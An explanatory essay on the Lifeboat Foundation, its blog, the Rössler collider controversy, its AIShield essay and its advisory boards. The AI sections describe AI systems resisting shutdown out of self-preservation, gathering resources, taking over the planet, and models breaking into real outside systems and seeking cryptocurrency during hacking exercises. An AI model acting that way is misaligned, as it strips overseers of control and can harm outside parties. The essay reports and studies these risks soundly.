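# Lifeboat News: the Lifeboat Foundation's blog on existential risk and AI

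## What Lifeboat News is, who runs it and what it publishes

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small US nonprofit that aims to protect humanity from existential risks. Eric Klien, a former web-hosting entrepreneur, founded it in 2002 and is still its president. The foundation publishes two things under the name Lifeboat News. One is a feed of short announcements about the people on its advisory boards, which list more than 3,000 members. The other, "Lifeboat News: The Blog", is a very large site where contributors post essays and, far more often, extracts from articles published elsewhere.

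An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in *Existential Risks* (2002), and it includes outcomes that some people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The foundation has sometimes used a narrower definition. Its *Existential Threats Outlook* (January 2007), a chart ranking threats by their probability over the next 25 years, counted only those that would kill everyone. The blog's contributors have never kept to either definition.

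### Klien and the founding

Klien came to the subject from business and libertarian politics. He worked from 1986 to 1991 for Time Trend Software, a maker of stock-analysis programs, and then, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien*, retired on his stock-market gains and moved to Las Vegas. He took up cronics in 1989 and served on an investment board at Alcor, an organisation that freezes people's bodies at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In 1993 he started the Atlantis Project, a plan to build Oceania, a floating city in the Caribbean that would be independent of existing governments. The plan drew press coverage in several countries, but nobody built the city. In 1995 he launched a web-hosting company, Colossus, which he sold in October 2005 to work on the foundation full-time.

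Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Philippe Van Nedervelde, then its international spokesperson, said in an interview posted on its blog (Lifeboat Foundation, 2007). Klien concluded from the attacks that advancing technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, which the foundation calls "Asymmetric Destructive Capability". He had gone to nanotechnology meetings at MIT in the late 1980s and expected far worse weapons than hijacked aircraft. He incorporated the foundation within months of the attacks.

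The foundation's stated mission is "encouraging scientific advancements while helping humanity survive existential risks". It lists genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics/AI among the technologies open to misuse "as we move towards the Singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to predict. The foundation wants these technologies as well as protection from them, which partly explains why so much of the blog is cheerful science news.

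The Lifeboat Foundation's home page lists twelve programs, on subjects from asteroids and bunkers to ageing and space habitats. It also has a job advertisement for a headquarters supervisor. The president will train the supervisor near Austin, Texas, which suggests that the centre of operations has moved there from Klien's Nevada. The organisation is small enough that the supervisor's duties run from financial paperwork to cleaning the headquarters.

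### The announcements feed

The feed is an RSS file, a list of short items that news-reading software can collect automatically. In the 48 hours to the evening of 1 May 2026, Lifeboat Foundation's *Lifeboat News* (2026) carried 15 items. Eleven promoted a book, paper or article by a board member. Two announced new members, a Dallas lawyer for the Legal Board and the founder of a Hong Kong space academy for the Space Settlement Board. One advertised a zero-gravity flight from Bordeaux with three astronauts, and another advertised a longevity summit in Addis Ababa with nine board members among the speakers.

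Fourteen of the 15 headlines contain the word "our", as in "by our Pei Wang", which suggests that the foundation picks items more for their connection to its own people than for their novelty. On 30 April 2026, for example, the foundation recommended Wang's 2013 book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* in the feed.

Nine of the eleven promoted works deal with AI at least in part, and they present differing views of it. On 30 April the feed promoted a paper on the harmful traits of AI companions and an article by Brian Wang forecasting that spending on AI data centres could bring economic growth above 18%. It then recommended the audio book of *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone will be able to control a highly advanced AI. The next day it recommended "Why the Elites Need You to Fear AI" by Ahmed Bouzid, who is less dismissive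 of the risk than his title suggests. In the extract in the feed, he calls the focus on risk justified and says AI in the hands of unbridled corporations almost inevitably becomes a weapon. But he complains that the public discussion overlooks how AI is lowering the barriers to who can create, build and be heard, which he believes is what makes the privileged uneasy.

The foundation added no comment to any of these, so readers can't tell from the feed whether it agrees with Yampolskiy. If there is an editorial line, it is loyalty to members. Klien's biography describes his method as "assembling the largest collection of the best people he can find", and the feed is what that method would produce, since it publicizes members without addressing their disagreements. Two days is a small sample, but the format leaves little room for anything else.

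### The blog, from commentary to extracts

In 2007, contributors used the blog to argue their views. Most of the ten posts from mid-May to mid-August quoted a news story, usually with the contributor's own comments. One contributor welcomed a NASA study of nuclear asteroid deflection for its clearer analysis of the options. Another asked how pointing Russian missiles at Europe would make Europeans less keen on missile defence. A member of the foundation's neuroscience board asked in an essay whether humanity could like itself if it saved itself and let chimpanzees die out.

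Longer pieces followed that August. Lifeboat Foundation's *Looking Human Extinction in the Face* compared adults' nervous reaction to talk of extinction with giggling in a school health class, and called for the field to receive hundreds of millions of dollars. In November the Lifeboat Foundation ran an appeal for its nanotechnology defence project, a plan for a free conference in the virtual world Second Life, and a spoof news report of a riot at a nanotechnology meeting. Early the next year the novelist David Brin contributed a long defence of reading Karl Marx. The same run of posts, which opens with Lifeboat Foundation's *Safeguarding Humanity*, also includes items cross-posted from Next Big Future, Brian Wang's technology news site, and the blog later moved further in that direction.

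Most of the blog is now aggregation: contributors republish extracts or summaries of other outlets' articles and add little or nothing. Page 44 of the blog's military category is a fair specimen. It opens with Lifeboat Foundation's *We Need a Far Better Plan for Dealing With Existential Threat*, in which a contributor reprints part of his or her own Newsweek opinion piece under a short introduction. The other six posts on the page are all extracts from outside reports, without comment:

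- NASA's search for volunteers for a simulated Mars mission
- glass debris from the Hiroshima bomb
- a warning by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about bioweapons designed with AI
- an algorithm that reconstructs what lies behind an obstacle
- a camera sensor for robots
- NASA's plan for warning the world of an asteroid

Three of the seven, counting the Newsweek piece, concern a threat on the scale the foundation exists to address. The blog was still covering other subjects in March 2026, when it carried Lifeboat Foundation's *New method predicts asthma attacks up to five years in advance*, which opens with a quotation from an unnamed "senior author".

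Sergio Tarrero, one of the contributors, adds very little of his own to what he posts. In the fifteen months to July 2024 he put up ten posts, nearly all of them videos with the makers' own descriptions pasted underneath (Tarrero, 2024). Five concern AI. Two of these feature Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and one features the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants a halt to AI development. The other two are an interview with Schmidt and a call for regulation from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. One post begins "For 4 hours, I tried" and describes a search for reasons why AI might spare humanity. The "I" is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but a visitor could easily take it for Tarrero. The Tegmark post includes the podcast's sponsors, with a discount code. Only two short sentences in the ten posts, recommending an interview with the philosopher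 David Pearce, look like Tarrero's own.

Posting requires an account. The site has a log-in for "authorized contributors", and several people who signed their posts have identified themselves as members of the foundation's boards. The blog's data record for the Newsweek piece, Lifeboat Foundation's *We Need a Far Better Plan for Dealing With Existential Threat* (2024), lists the writer only as author number 267. If the numbers run in sequence, the foundation has issued hundreds of accounts. Tarrero's ten posts in fifteen months are a small fraction of the blog's output, so other people must supply most of it.

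### How big it is

The blog shows its posts newest first, ten to a page, so its page numbers give an estimate of how many it has published. In January 2025, the ten posts from May to August 2007 described above were on page 12,277. That implies about 123,000 posts from that point on, or 19 a day over some 6,400 days. By April 2026, the same method gave a total above 150,000, which implies more than 50 posts a day since January 2025.

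WordPress, the software behind the blog, numbers posts, drafts, revisions and uploaded images in the same series, so the numbers in the blog's data records can't be used to count posts. The Newsweek piece of February 2024 is numbered 183,535, about 60,000 more than the number of posts the page count supports almost a year later.

The numbers do, however, set an upper limit on how many posts the blog had at a given date. Otto Rössler, a German chaos researcher whose warnings about particle physics once filled much of the blog, published *Black Holes Are Different* there on 30 July 2011. The software numbered it 1,986, so the blog had at most about 2,000 posts at that date. It published nearly all of its posts after that, at an average of about 25 a day up to January 2025.

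Although the foundation's mission concerns existential risk, little more than 1% of the blog's posts carry that label. In November 2024 the oldest posts in Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the 'existential risks' category* (2007) were on page 146, which at ten posts a page makes about 1,460 posts. Contributors choose the labels, and some relevant posts surely lack this one, but no plausible number of missing labels would make existential risk the blog's main subject.

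### What a digest like this is good for

The argument for the blog in its current form is that it is free and covers many subjects. Someone who works on pandemics can find asteroid news and AI warnings in the same place, and its extracts lead readers to articles they would not have looked for.

*Risk Assessment is Hard (computationally and otherwise)*, a Lifeboat Foundation post from April 2012, offers a more ambitious defence. Its contributor argued that even if every risk had a known size on one common scale, choosing which to prevent would be difficult, because most measures are all-or-nothing: a town either builds a filter or does not. With a budget of 80 and risks of size 50, 40 and 35, preventing the biggest risk, the obvious choice, leaves 30 unspent (the post mistakenly gives 15), while preventing the two smaller ones uses 75. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and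 they know of no method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Choosing among real risks is even harder because nobody knows their true sizes. The contributor inferred that no single body should expect to rank them correctly, and saw the foundation as an umbrella under which people can work on different risks without first agreeing on which matters most.

That is a decent argument for tolerating many research programs, but a much weaker one for a digest, whose readers have little time and need somebody to choose for them. On 24 November 2021 the Lifeboat Foundation (2021) posted an item on Google's quantum computer, a video titled "Coal Is Dead. The True Cost Of Coal Will Shock You!!" and another on how many steps a day reduce the risk of death. Nothing on the page marks one as more important than another, and hardly any reader can sort through 50 posts a day.

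The blog had once carried the opposite view. "Risks Not Worth Worrying About", dated 21 August 2007 in Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the 'lifeboat' category* (2007), argued that the foundation had limited money and time and must ignore some risks to do any good on others. It proposed rules for choosing which to ignore, such as setting aside any danger whose probability nobody can affect. Accidents at particle accelerators were first on its list of dangers to ignore. The post pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for four billion years, with energies up to a million times higher than any machine can reach, without destroying it.

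### Rössler, Funk and moderation

Four years later, accelerator accidents were the blog's main topic. Rössler wrote nine of ten consecutive posts from late April to late May 2011, and seven of the ten that the Lifeboat Foundation (2011) published between 25 October and 7 November. Rössler, of the University of Tübingen, is well regarded in chaos theory, where a standard example is named after him, but his posts were about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. He believed it could destroy the Earth.

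His reasoning starts from a result of Einstein's of 1907. A clock low in a gravitational field ticks more slowly than one higher up, so that the interval between ticks grows by a factor of 1 + z, where z is the gravitational redshift. Rössler (2011) claimed that three other quantities change by the same factor:

- Time: T(low) = T(high) × (1 + z)
- Length: L(low) = L(high) × (1 + z)
- Mass: M(low) = M(high) / (1 + z)
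- Charge: Ch(low) = Ch(high) / (1 + z)

He named this the Telemach theorem, after the initials. At the surface of a black hole z is infinite, so on this view a black hole has no electric charge. He also held that it cannot evaporate, contrary to Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes radiate and that very small ones vanish almost at once. In *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet*, Rössler (2011) argued that the collider might make tiny black holes that its detectors would miss. Any that moved slower than 11 kilometres a second would stay inside the Earth, grow exponentially and shrink the planet to two centimetres within a few years. By May 2011 he put the probability at 8%.

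The charge equation is the weakest part of Rössler's argument. He derived it by assuming that charge keeps a fixed ratio to mass. In standard physics that ratio changes, because a distant observer assigns less energy to a particle deep in a gravitational field but still measures the same charge from its electric field. Rössler knew that his result contradicted the conservation of charge and presented it as revolutionary.

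Physicists' answer did not depend on winning this argument. The Register's *The LHC will implode the Moon or PUT OUT THE SUN* (2010) reported that they expected any microscopic black hole to decay before reaching the detector walls. If some were stable, cosmic rays would have been making them throughout history, and the Earth and other bodies would have trapped them. Those bodies still exist, so the holes must grow too slowly to matter.

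Rössler replied that black holes made by cosmic rays fly straight through ordinary planets, and that the dense core of a neutron star, which might stop them, is a frictionless fluid in which they cannot grow. An unsigned post on the blog responded in spring 2012, in the same run of posts as Lifeboat Foundation's *Consideration for Sub-Millisecond Pulsars (or the Lack Thereof)*. Its writer pointed to Sirius B, a white dwarf, or burnt-out star, far denser than the Earth. Sirius B would almost certainly have caught such a black hole early in its life, and it has lasted some 100 million years since. The years since Rössler's forecast are even stronger evidence against it. In 2011 he gave the Earth perhaps five years, and the collider went on to run at much higher energies.

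Other contributors argued back too. Steve Nerlich, a member of the Space Settlement Board who called himself a "Death-by-LHC skeptic", posted a podcast on why the collider would not kill anyone. Another post quoted the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow on the LHC's safety to counter what its writer called "the codswallop frequently expressed here".

The foundation itself did little. In spring 2012 its "Web Admin" put a disclaimer on at least two of Rössler's posts, saying that they expressed individual sentiment and not the foundation's views. In one of them, Rössler had accused CERN's director and two physicists of scientific fraud. Some posts were also deleted. Rössler complained that Tom Kerwick, a fellow contributor who disagreed with him about the danger, "innocently censors my best blogs", and begged him not to erase the latest one. In the same post he offered to apologise for using so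 much space if Kerwick could convince him.

Rössler's critics also complained that the blog deleted comments. A commenter on an online forum popular with people worried about AI risk wrote that Rössler and another contributor, Matt Funk, matched many items on a checklist for spotting cranks, and that he had unsubscribed when the blog began removing his comments. As an example, he cited an April 2011 post of Funk's treatise on economics and evolution for "the inhabitants of small islands". An unsigned summary that matches the treatise appeared among Rössler's posts that spring. It promises a theory of value that unites economics, astrophysics and biology, and derives from it a strategy for sustainable development and lessons about central banking and the Second Amendment to the US Constitution.

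The charge that the blog runs crank material is hard to dispute, but the charge that it removed criticism rests on one person's account, and some surviving pages suggest it had no general policy of doing so. Rössler's post *I herewith Challenge my 11 CERN-supporting Colleagues* gave eleven physicists, one of whom had already died, eleven days to refute him, and the foundation left a series of hostile comments below it. One reader called him a quack. Another claimed to have refereed the Telemach paper for a physics journal and rejected it as full of errors. Rössler answered that he had never received the report. Moderation seems to have depended on who was moderating that week. Rössler's posts from spring 2011 were still on the blog in April 2026.

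## AIShield and the foundation's position on AI risk

The foundation's fullest statement on AI is *AIShield*, an undated essay on its website by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, the computer scientists Daniel Berleant and Alexey Potapov, and unnamed fellow members of the foundation's Scientific Advisory Board. An open licence lets anyone copy and adapt the essay.

AIShield is one of twelve programs listed on the Lifeboat Foundation's home page, along with AsteroidShield, BioShield (engineered diseases), NanoShield (nanotechnology weapons), InternetShield and ScientificFreedomShield. The other six are LifeShield Bunkers, Space Habitats, a project for tracking work on existential risk, and three "Preservers", which deal with practical skills, ageing and early warning of attacks.

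Bach and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. They define friendly AI as an AGI that would have a positive effect on humanity. They took the idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent. AIShield's definition refers only to the outcome, so nobody could be sure that an AGI was friendly until its effects were known.

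### The argument

Bach and colleagues expect that the first AGI will not be friendly, for two reasons. First, self-awareness may arise spontaneously when complex subsystems interact, perhaps within the internet, so people may create an AGI by accident. Second, hardly any AI in development is designed to be Friendly AI. The second reason is much stronger, because the first confuses self-awareness with general intelligence, although their own definition of AGI concerns only what a machine can do.

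Bach and colleagues also argue that people must not keep AGIs as slaves and must give them equal rights, because AGIs that overtake humans will otherwise be less inclined to grant humans rights. They say developers should question advanced AIs frequently for signs of self-awareness, to avoid needless cruelty. Their example is an AGI that first emerges in a sex robot and feels that "she" is a slave. They would also improve conditions on factory farms, to give AGIs a better example of how to treat less intelligent creatures. Questioning is a weak test for today's chatbots, which learn from human writing and can describe feelings whether or not they have any.

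They then describe three ways an AGI could do great harm. One is that people give it malevolent goals. For example, a repressive dictatorship could use an AGI as an extremely powerful tool. They consider this danger relatively easy to understand and manage.

Another is rebellion, a favourite theme of science fiction. Bach and colleagues think it unlikely, because aggression, jealousy and ruthless self-preservation are products of evolution, and engineers would have no reason to build them into a machine. They make an exception for cyborgs and simulations of the human brain, which might behave like people.

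Bach and colleagues say the most important danger is that an AGI does harm while pursuing a good goal. Suppose its makers tell it to eradicate malaria. They expect a new drug or a campaign against mosquitoes, but they have specified only a world without malaria. Eradicating all mammals, including humans, would also achieve that, because the parasites that infect people would have nobody left to infect. The AGI could do this without malice and, Bach and colleagues add, without even being especially literal-minded.

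A ban on killing would deal with that case but not with their other example, which shows how an AGI can make its makers' mistakes permanent by doing exactly what they ask. If Plato had somehow built a superhuman AGI, he would probably have told it to create the perfect Platonic society. A well-designed machine would have done so and preserved that society forever, which would have pleased Plato but deprived everyone since of more than two thousand years of social advances.

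Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to pursue two dangerous sub-goals, preserving itself and gathering resources. A machine that is switched off cannot eradicate malaria, and one with more money and computers can probably do it sooner. Much of the danger that Bach and colleagues dismissed when they discussed rebellion therefore remains. A machine with no survival instinct may still resist a shutdown if staying on helps it finish its task.

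AI models have since caused harm on a small scale while pursuing a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises because they reasoned in a biased way about whether the targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, although one model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed.

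In the last part of AIShield, Bach and colleagues sort the risks by whether AI cooperates or competes with people. In the cooperation paradigm, AI is a tool of superhuman power, and people suffer from getting what they want. Robot companions might end people's emotional need for one another, causing the population to collapse. Robots that build more robots might strip the Earth of its resources, and people who no longer had to work might deteriorate as a species. In the competition paradigm, AIs have agendas of their own. They might take over and remake the planet to suit themselves, for instance by removing the oxygen. The two paradigms can also combine, as when an army builds ruthlessly obedient robot soldiers that eventually destroy it too.

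Bach and colleagues offer more on cooperation, suggesting economic systems that reward care for the environment and laws against giving robots certain human-like traits. On tiny robots that overrun the planet, they admit that "we don't know how to do it" and call for debate. The malaria machine is the danger they rank highest, but their classification handles it worst. It fits neither paradigm well because it obeys its instructions and also threatens everyone alive.

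### Two contradictions

Bach and colleagues call unintended consequences the most important danger, but they write that the main focus today should be on people who deliberately give AGI malevolent goals. They reason that many people are already trying to prevent "Rogue AGI" because Elon Musk and others have raised the alarm about it. They compare this to Y2K, the date bug in older software, where worry beforehand helped prevent a disaster.

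That could make sense if unintended consequences already had plenty of researchers, because a newcomer might then do more good working on dictators, even if unintended consequences were the larger danger. But Bach and colleagues end their discussion of unintended consequences by complaining that "all too little research" has gone into them. They also use "rogue" as their heading for rebellion from human-like drives, a danger they think small, so it is unclear whether the people Musk alarmed are working on the right problem. The Y2K comparison is also poor, because programmers knew how to fix the date bug and nobody yet knows how to give an AGI safe goals. The contradiction can't be resolved as the text stands, probably because someone added the passage about Musk to an older draft without revising the rest.

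The other contradiction concerns emotion. Bach and colleagues want AGIs to have empathy, "so they feel our pain and share our hopes", but they call human emotions and drives pointless and dangerous in a machine. One way to resolve this is to say that only hostile emotions are dangerous. A better resolution comes from Potapov's own research, in which empathy involves no emotion.

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Potapov and Rodionov addressed the problem that an agent built to maximise rewards may seize control of the rewards, or force people to smile instead of making them happy. They proposed using rewards only to start the agent off. The agent should work out which states of the world the rewards point to, and come to value those states in themselves. It should also have empathy, by which they mean that it builds models of the other agents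 around it, infers what those agents value and adopts those values as its own.

One of their experiments tested whether an agent keeps values that others have taught it. They put a simple learning program in a small artificial world with one dangerous state, which its ordinary rewards did not reflect. For a while it also received "social" rewards that did reflect the danger. Then the social rewards stopped, the ordinary rewards changed at random, and the program updated its estimates by this rule:

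Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + (1 − γ)γₘQ′(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s, r is the reward it has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The learning rate α sets how fast the estimate changes, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The new term is Q′, weighted by γₘ, which stores what the program learned while it received social rewards, so that learning still influences its choices after those rewards end. Potapov and Rodionov concluded that the approach is feasible, at least in a world this simple.

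If "empathy" in AIShield means this, the contradiction disappears, though "feel our pain" becomes a figure of speech. But an agent that adopts the values of those around it will adopt bad values from bad people, which brings back the danger of malevolent goals. Potapov and Rodionov avoided this problem by assuming, as a first step, that the other agents have perfect values.

### Equal rights for machines

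The argument for equal rights also seems to depend on an AGI having human emotions. An AGI that denies people rights because they once denied it rights sounds resentful, and Bach and colleagues do not expect a typical AGI to have that kind of mind. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, argues for AI rights without assuming resentment.

The argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If an AGI's goals differ from the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or reprogram it, since a system that shares 40% of the developer's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AGI can foresee this and has reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

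Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would probably not help. People could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs grew more capable, and it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AGIs rights that companies already have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. AGIs and people could then make a very large number of small trades that each benefit both sides. War would destroy all future gains from this trade, so peace would become the better strategy.

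This works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even to an AGI that is better at every job. If the AGI is short of computer chips, it may prefer to pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which people also need to live, its best move is to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". The argument supports AIShield's hunch that rights for AIs could protect people, but only under certain economic conditions, and it doesn't show that the rights need to be equal.

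The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opposes giving AIs any rights. As Landymore reported in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, Bengio points to experiments in which advanced models already show signs of self-preservation, and he fears that rights would leave people unable to switch off a dangerous one. This is a serious objection to AIShield, because equal rights would presumably include a right to life. It is a weaker objection to Salib and Goldstein's position, since courts can dissolve a company that has every right on their list. But an AI with its own money could rent computers that its developer does not control, and a legal power to switch it off might then be of little use.

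### MIRI's change of course

The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* gives the same answer to AI risk. It warns that robotics could become dangerous "as early as 2035" and calls Friendly AI, as proposed by the Singularity Institute, the best solution. The institute changed its name in January 2013, but the foundation was still using the old one in March 2026.

MIRI, formerly SIAI, has changed its thinking. By 2024 it had concluded that human extinction is the default result of further AI development. It now gives priority to governance and public warning, continues some technical research, and calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had criticised the institute for neglecting politics and quoted its prediction that any AI regulations to come out of Congress would be "completely unworkable".

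The foundation says in its FAQ that slowing dangerous technologies is usually not feasible, and that it will try to speed up defences against them. It makes exceptions, such as keeping the recipes for deadly viruses off the internet, but not for AI. It therefore recommends a plan that MIRI no longer relies on, and is generally sceptical of the kind of measure MIRI now wants.

The foundation and the institute never agreed on machine rights. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, published under the institute's name, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) called it misguided to assign rights to all intelligent machines. They wanted engineers to build systems that promote what humans value. Roman Yampolskiy is the computer scientist whose book the announcements feed recommended in April 2026.

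### Revisions and follow-up

AIShield came after the foundation's first four programs, which launched in August 2006 and dealt with diseases, information, nanotechnology and space habitats, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). An AI program was still only planned late that year. Parts of AIShield were written or revised in 2013 or later, since they refer to MIRI by its present name.

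The text by Bach and colleagues shows little sign of revision since. The foundation's only change between June 2025 and April 2026 was to add a slogan at the top: "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI." The passage about Musk stayed the same.

The closest thing to a research project is a chatbot. The foundation announced it in April 2015, complaining that most Friendly AI research "just produces papers" (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). It was meant to teach the public about AI's risks and benefits and help develop algorithms for future Friendly AI. The prototype combined one program on the foundation's site with another hosted elsewhere. According to the foundation's *Interactive Friendly AI*, the key goals were to develop empathy and to assemble data showing that a peaceful world is better than a violent one. Visitors had to spell accurately, and the chatbot worked best if they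 typed one sentence at a time, which suggests that the program was simple and far from meeting those goals.

Potapov's work on empathy is real research, but he and Rodionov listed their affiliations as a Russian AI group and two universities, not the foundation. In January 2025, nearly ten years after the chatbot's launch, the Lifeboat Foundation was still asking visitors for money to help begin "the early steps in constructing an AIShield".

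## The advisory boards and what membership means

The advisory boards are the largest part of the Lifeboat Foundation. They are lists of scientists, writers and public figures, sorted by subject. Board members wrote AIShield and most of the works that the announcements feed promotes. The foundation calls the boards a think tank, but its critics suspect that most members do little beyond appearing on the list.

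### How someone joins

Membership usually begins with an invitation. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation*, the foundation invited Munthe, a professor of practical philosophy there, as an expert on ethics. The university named three well-known ethicists already on the board, Peter Singer, Arthur Caplan and J. J. C. Smart, and repeated the foundation's mission statement. It did not mention duties, meetings or how long Munthe would serve.

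What a member agrees to do is therefore unclear. The main job seems to be discussion, judging by the foundation's descriptions of three boards, which the online encyclopedia SourceWatch copied in July 2013. The Religion/Spirituality Board discussed how religion affects existential risks, and the Human-Nonhuman Relationship Board the ethics of how people treat other species. The Sustainability Board looked for ways to maintain energy and food supplies with less pollution.

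The foundation also gives the member a profile page, written in the third person. Lifeboat Foundation's *Mustafa Suleyman*, for example, profiles the head of Microsoft's AI division and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. It ranges from his work on Microsoft's Copilot assistant to the sweets he sold wholesale at school, with links to press articles and videos throughout, but it doesn't mention anything he has done for the foundation.

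The foundation announces new members in its feed and issues a press release when membership reaches a round number. Its 1,500th member, in August 2011, was John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. About half of the release was about his paper *Accelerating AI* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2011). The paper argues that competing states cannot effectively ban or regulate AI, because each could gain a military advantage from it, and that governments should support friendly AI instead. Members who later publish a book or speak at a conference can expect an item in the feed.

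Separately from the boards, the foundation sells memberships to the public. Members can ask for a free book, such as *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil or *Our Final Hour* by the astronomer Martin Rees, and those at "Executive Class" or above can join the board members' discussion forum. In its appeal for members, the foundation says that more members give it "more muscle when interacting with lawmakers, the press, and the public", and that the number of donors matters as much as the size of their gifts. It may well think about the boards in the same way, which would explain their large size.

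### More members, fewer programs

The boards grew fastest in the foundation's first ten years. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008) announced its 500th member, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, in January 2008. It had 1,500 members on 38 boards by August 2011, and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram joined as number 1,600 three months later. The total is now more than 3,000. If it is still close to 3,000, the boards have gained about eight members a month since Wolfram joined, a quarter of the rate in late 2011.

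The total also seems to include people who have died. In Klien's biography, the Lifeboat Foundation counts five Nobel laureates among the 3,000, and two of them, the economists Daniel Kahneman and Clive Granger, are on a separate memorial board.

The number of programs has not kept pace with the number of members. The foundation had 21 programs when it had 200 members, 24 when it had 500 and 26 when it had 1,500. Its home page now lists twelve. The foundation says its members develop the programs, so one would expect fifteen times as many members to have produced more. It may have merged some programs or left minor ones off the page, and having fewer would be no loss if members were putting more work into each, but AIShield has hardly changed in years.

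### Members from the AI field

Besides Suleyman, the boards include Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who is executive director of the Future of Life Institute. They have also included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Nick Bostrom.

Jaan Tallinn is the member whose work is closest to the foundation's mission. After making his name as a founding engineer of Skype, he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and he gives money to other organisations working on catastrophic risks. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jaan Tallinn* doesn't mention either organisation or his donations. It opens with a long extract from a Credit Suisse article about Skype, written in 2006, three years after the software launched, then describes his 1989 computer game and his thesis on travelling between stars by warping space-time. The only sign of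 his later career is a link to a talk on the risks of AI. Tallinn is one of the best examples the foundation could use to show visitors that serious people work on existential risk, but its page presents him as a programmer.

These members don't say much about the foundation either. The Future of Life Institute's page *Jaan Tallinn* lists his places on a United Nations advisory body, the board of the Center for AI Safety and the Board of Sponsors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but not his place on Lifeboat's boards. Bostrom's twenty-page *Curriculum Vitae* includes his Swedish student grants and his selection as a "Big Thinker" by Kurzweil's website, but never mentions the foundation. The CV has no section for advisory boards, so he may have had nowhere to put it. Tallinn has done more than join a board, since the cryptocurrency news site Protos includes him among the foundation's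 listed donors in *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*.

### Prestige, and what it costs

The foundation argues that its boards can do more because they are large. In the release about McGinnis, it says that most organisations have advisory boards too small to do more than give some advice, while its think tank "provides action as well as words". It says members have developed programs, written reports, given money, posted on the blog, made educational videos, joined the staff, started forums and organised events. It also values what it calls "cognitive diversity". With philosophers, biologists, lawyers and space experts on the same boards, someone may notice a danger that specialists in one field have neglected.

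A commenter on an online forum complained that people kept putting the foundation on lists of existential-risk nonprofits, although it did not appear to do anything useful. A second commenter replied with another defence of the foundation, that it seemed to be trying to raise the prestige of work on existential risk. The second commenter respected some of the people on the boards but was unsure what to conclude from their membership, or how to compare the foundation with groups that work on the risks directly.

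The first commenter thought that a respected name on a board doesn't show that the person has examined and approved of the foundation's work, because joining has no apparent downside for the member or the foundation. But the name still attracts donations and more members, whose names attract others in turn. The commenter also thought some of the foundation's projects were too ridiculous to bring prestige to anything. The maintainer of the careers list accepted the complaint and promised to update the list's front page. Even if the foundation did some good through prestige, the maintainer knew of nobody who suggested donating to it.

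New members' own announcements support the claim that well-known members attract others. In *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006), the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer told his readers that he was joining Kurzweil, the novelists David Brin and Gregory Benford, and "two -- count 'em, two -- Nobel Laureates". Rebecca Costa's press release about her own appointment, *Renown Sociobiologist and Futurist, Rebecca D. Costa, Joins Lifeboat Foundation Advisory Board* (2018), also mentioned Kurzweil and several Nobel laureates. Munthe's university cited the three ethicists. The other members were impressive enough to make joining worth announcing, whether or not the foundation had achieved anything.

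Sawyer's post is also good evidence for the prestige defence. He quoted the foundation's objection to the US government putting the recipe for the 1918 flu virus on the internet, and a reader replied that they had no idea anyone was considering it. That is only one reader, but the method is supposed to work this way. A popular novelist joins a board, and people who came for the novels learn about a danger they had never heard of. The method probably worked better in 2006, when few organisations dealt with existential risk as a whole, than it does now that the heads of AI companies discuss human extinction in public.

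The two laureates Sawyer meant were Granger and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The foundation named Wilczek as a member when it reached 200 members. Its January 2008 announcement named three laureates but not him, and he is not among the five in Klien's biography. That count includes members who have died, so he presumably left or the foundation removed him, perhaps as early as 2007. Neither seems to have publicly given a reason. His case shows a weakness in using the boards as evidence of support, because the foundation publicises arrivals much more than departures. Anyone who joined because of Wilczek would have had to notice on their own that his name was gone.

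### What members do

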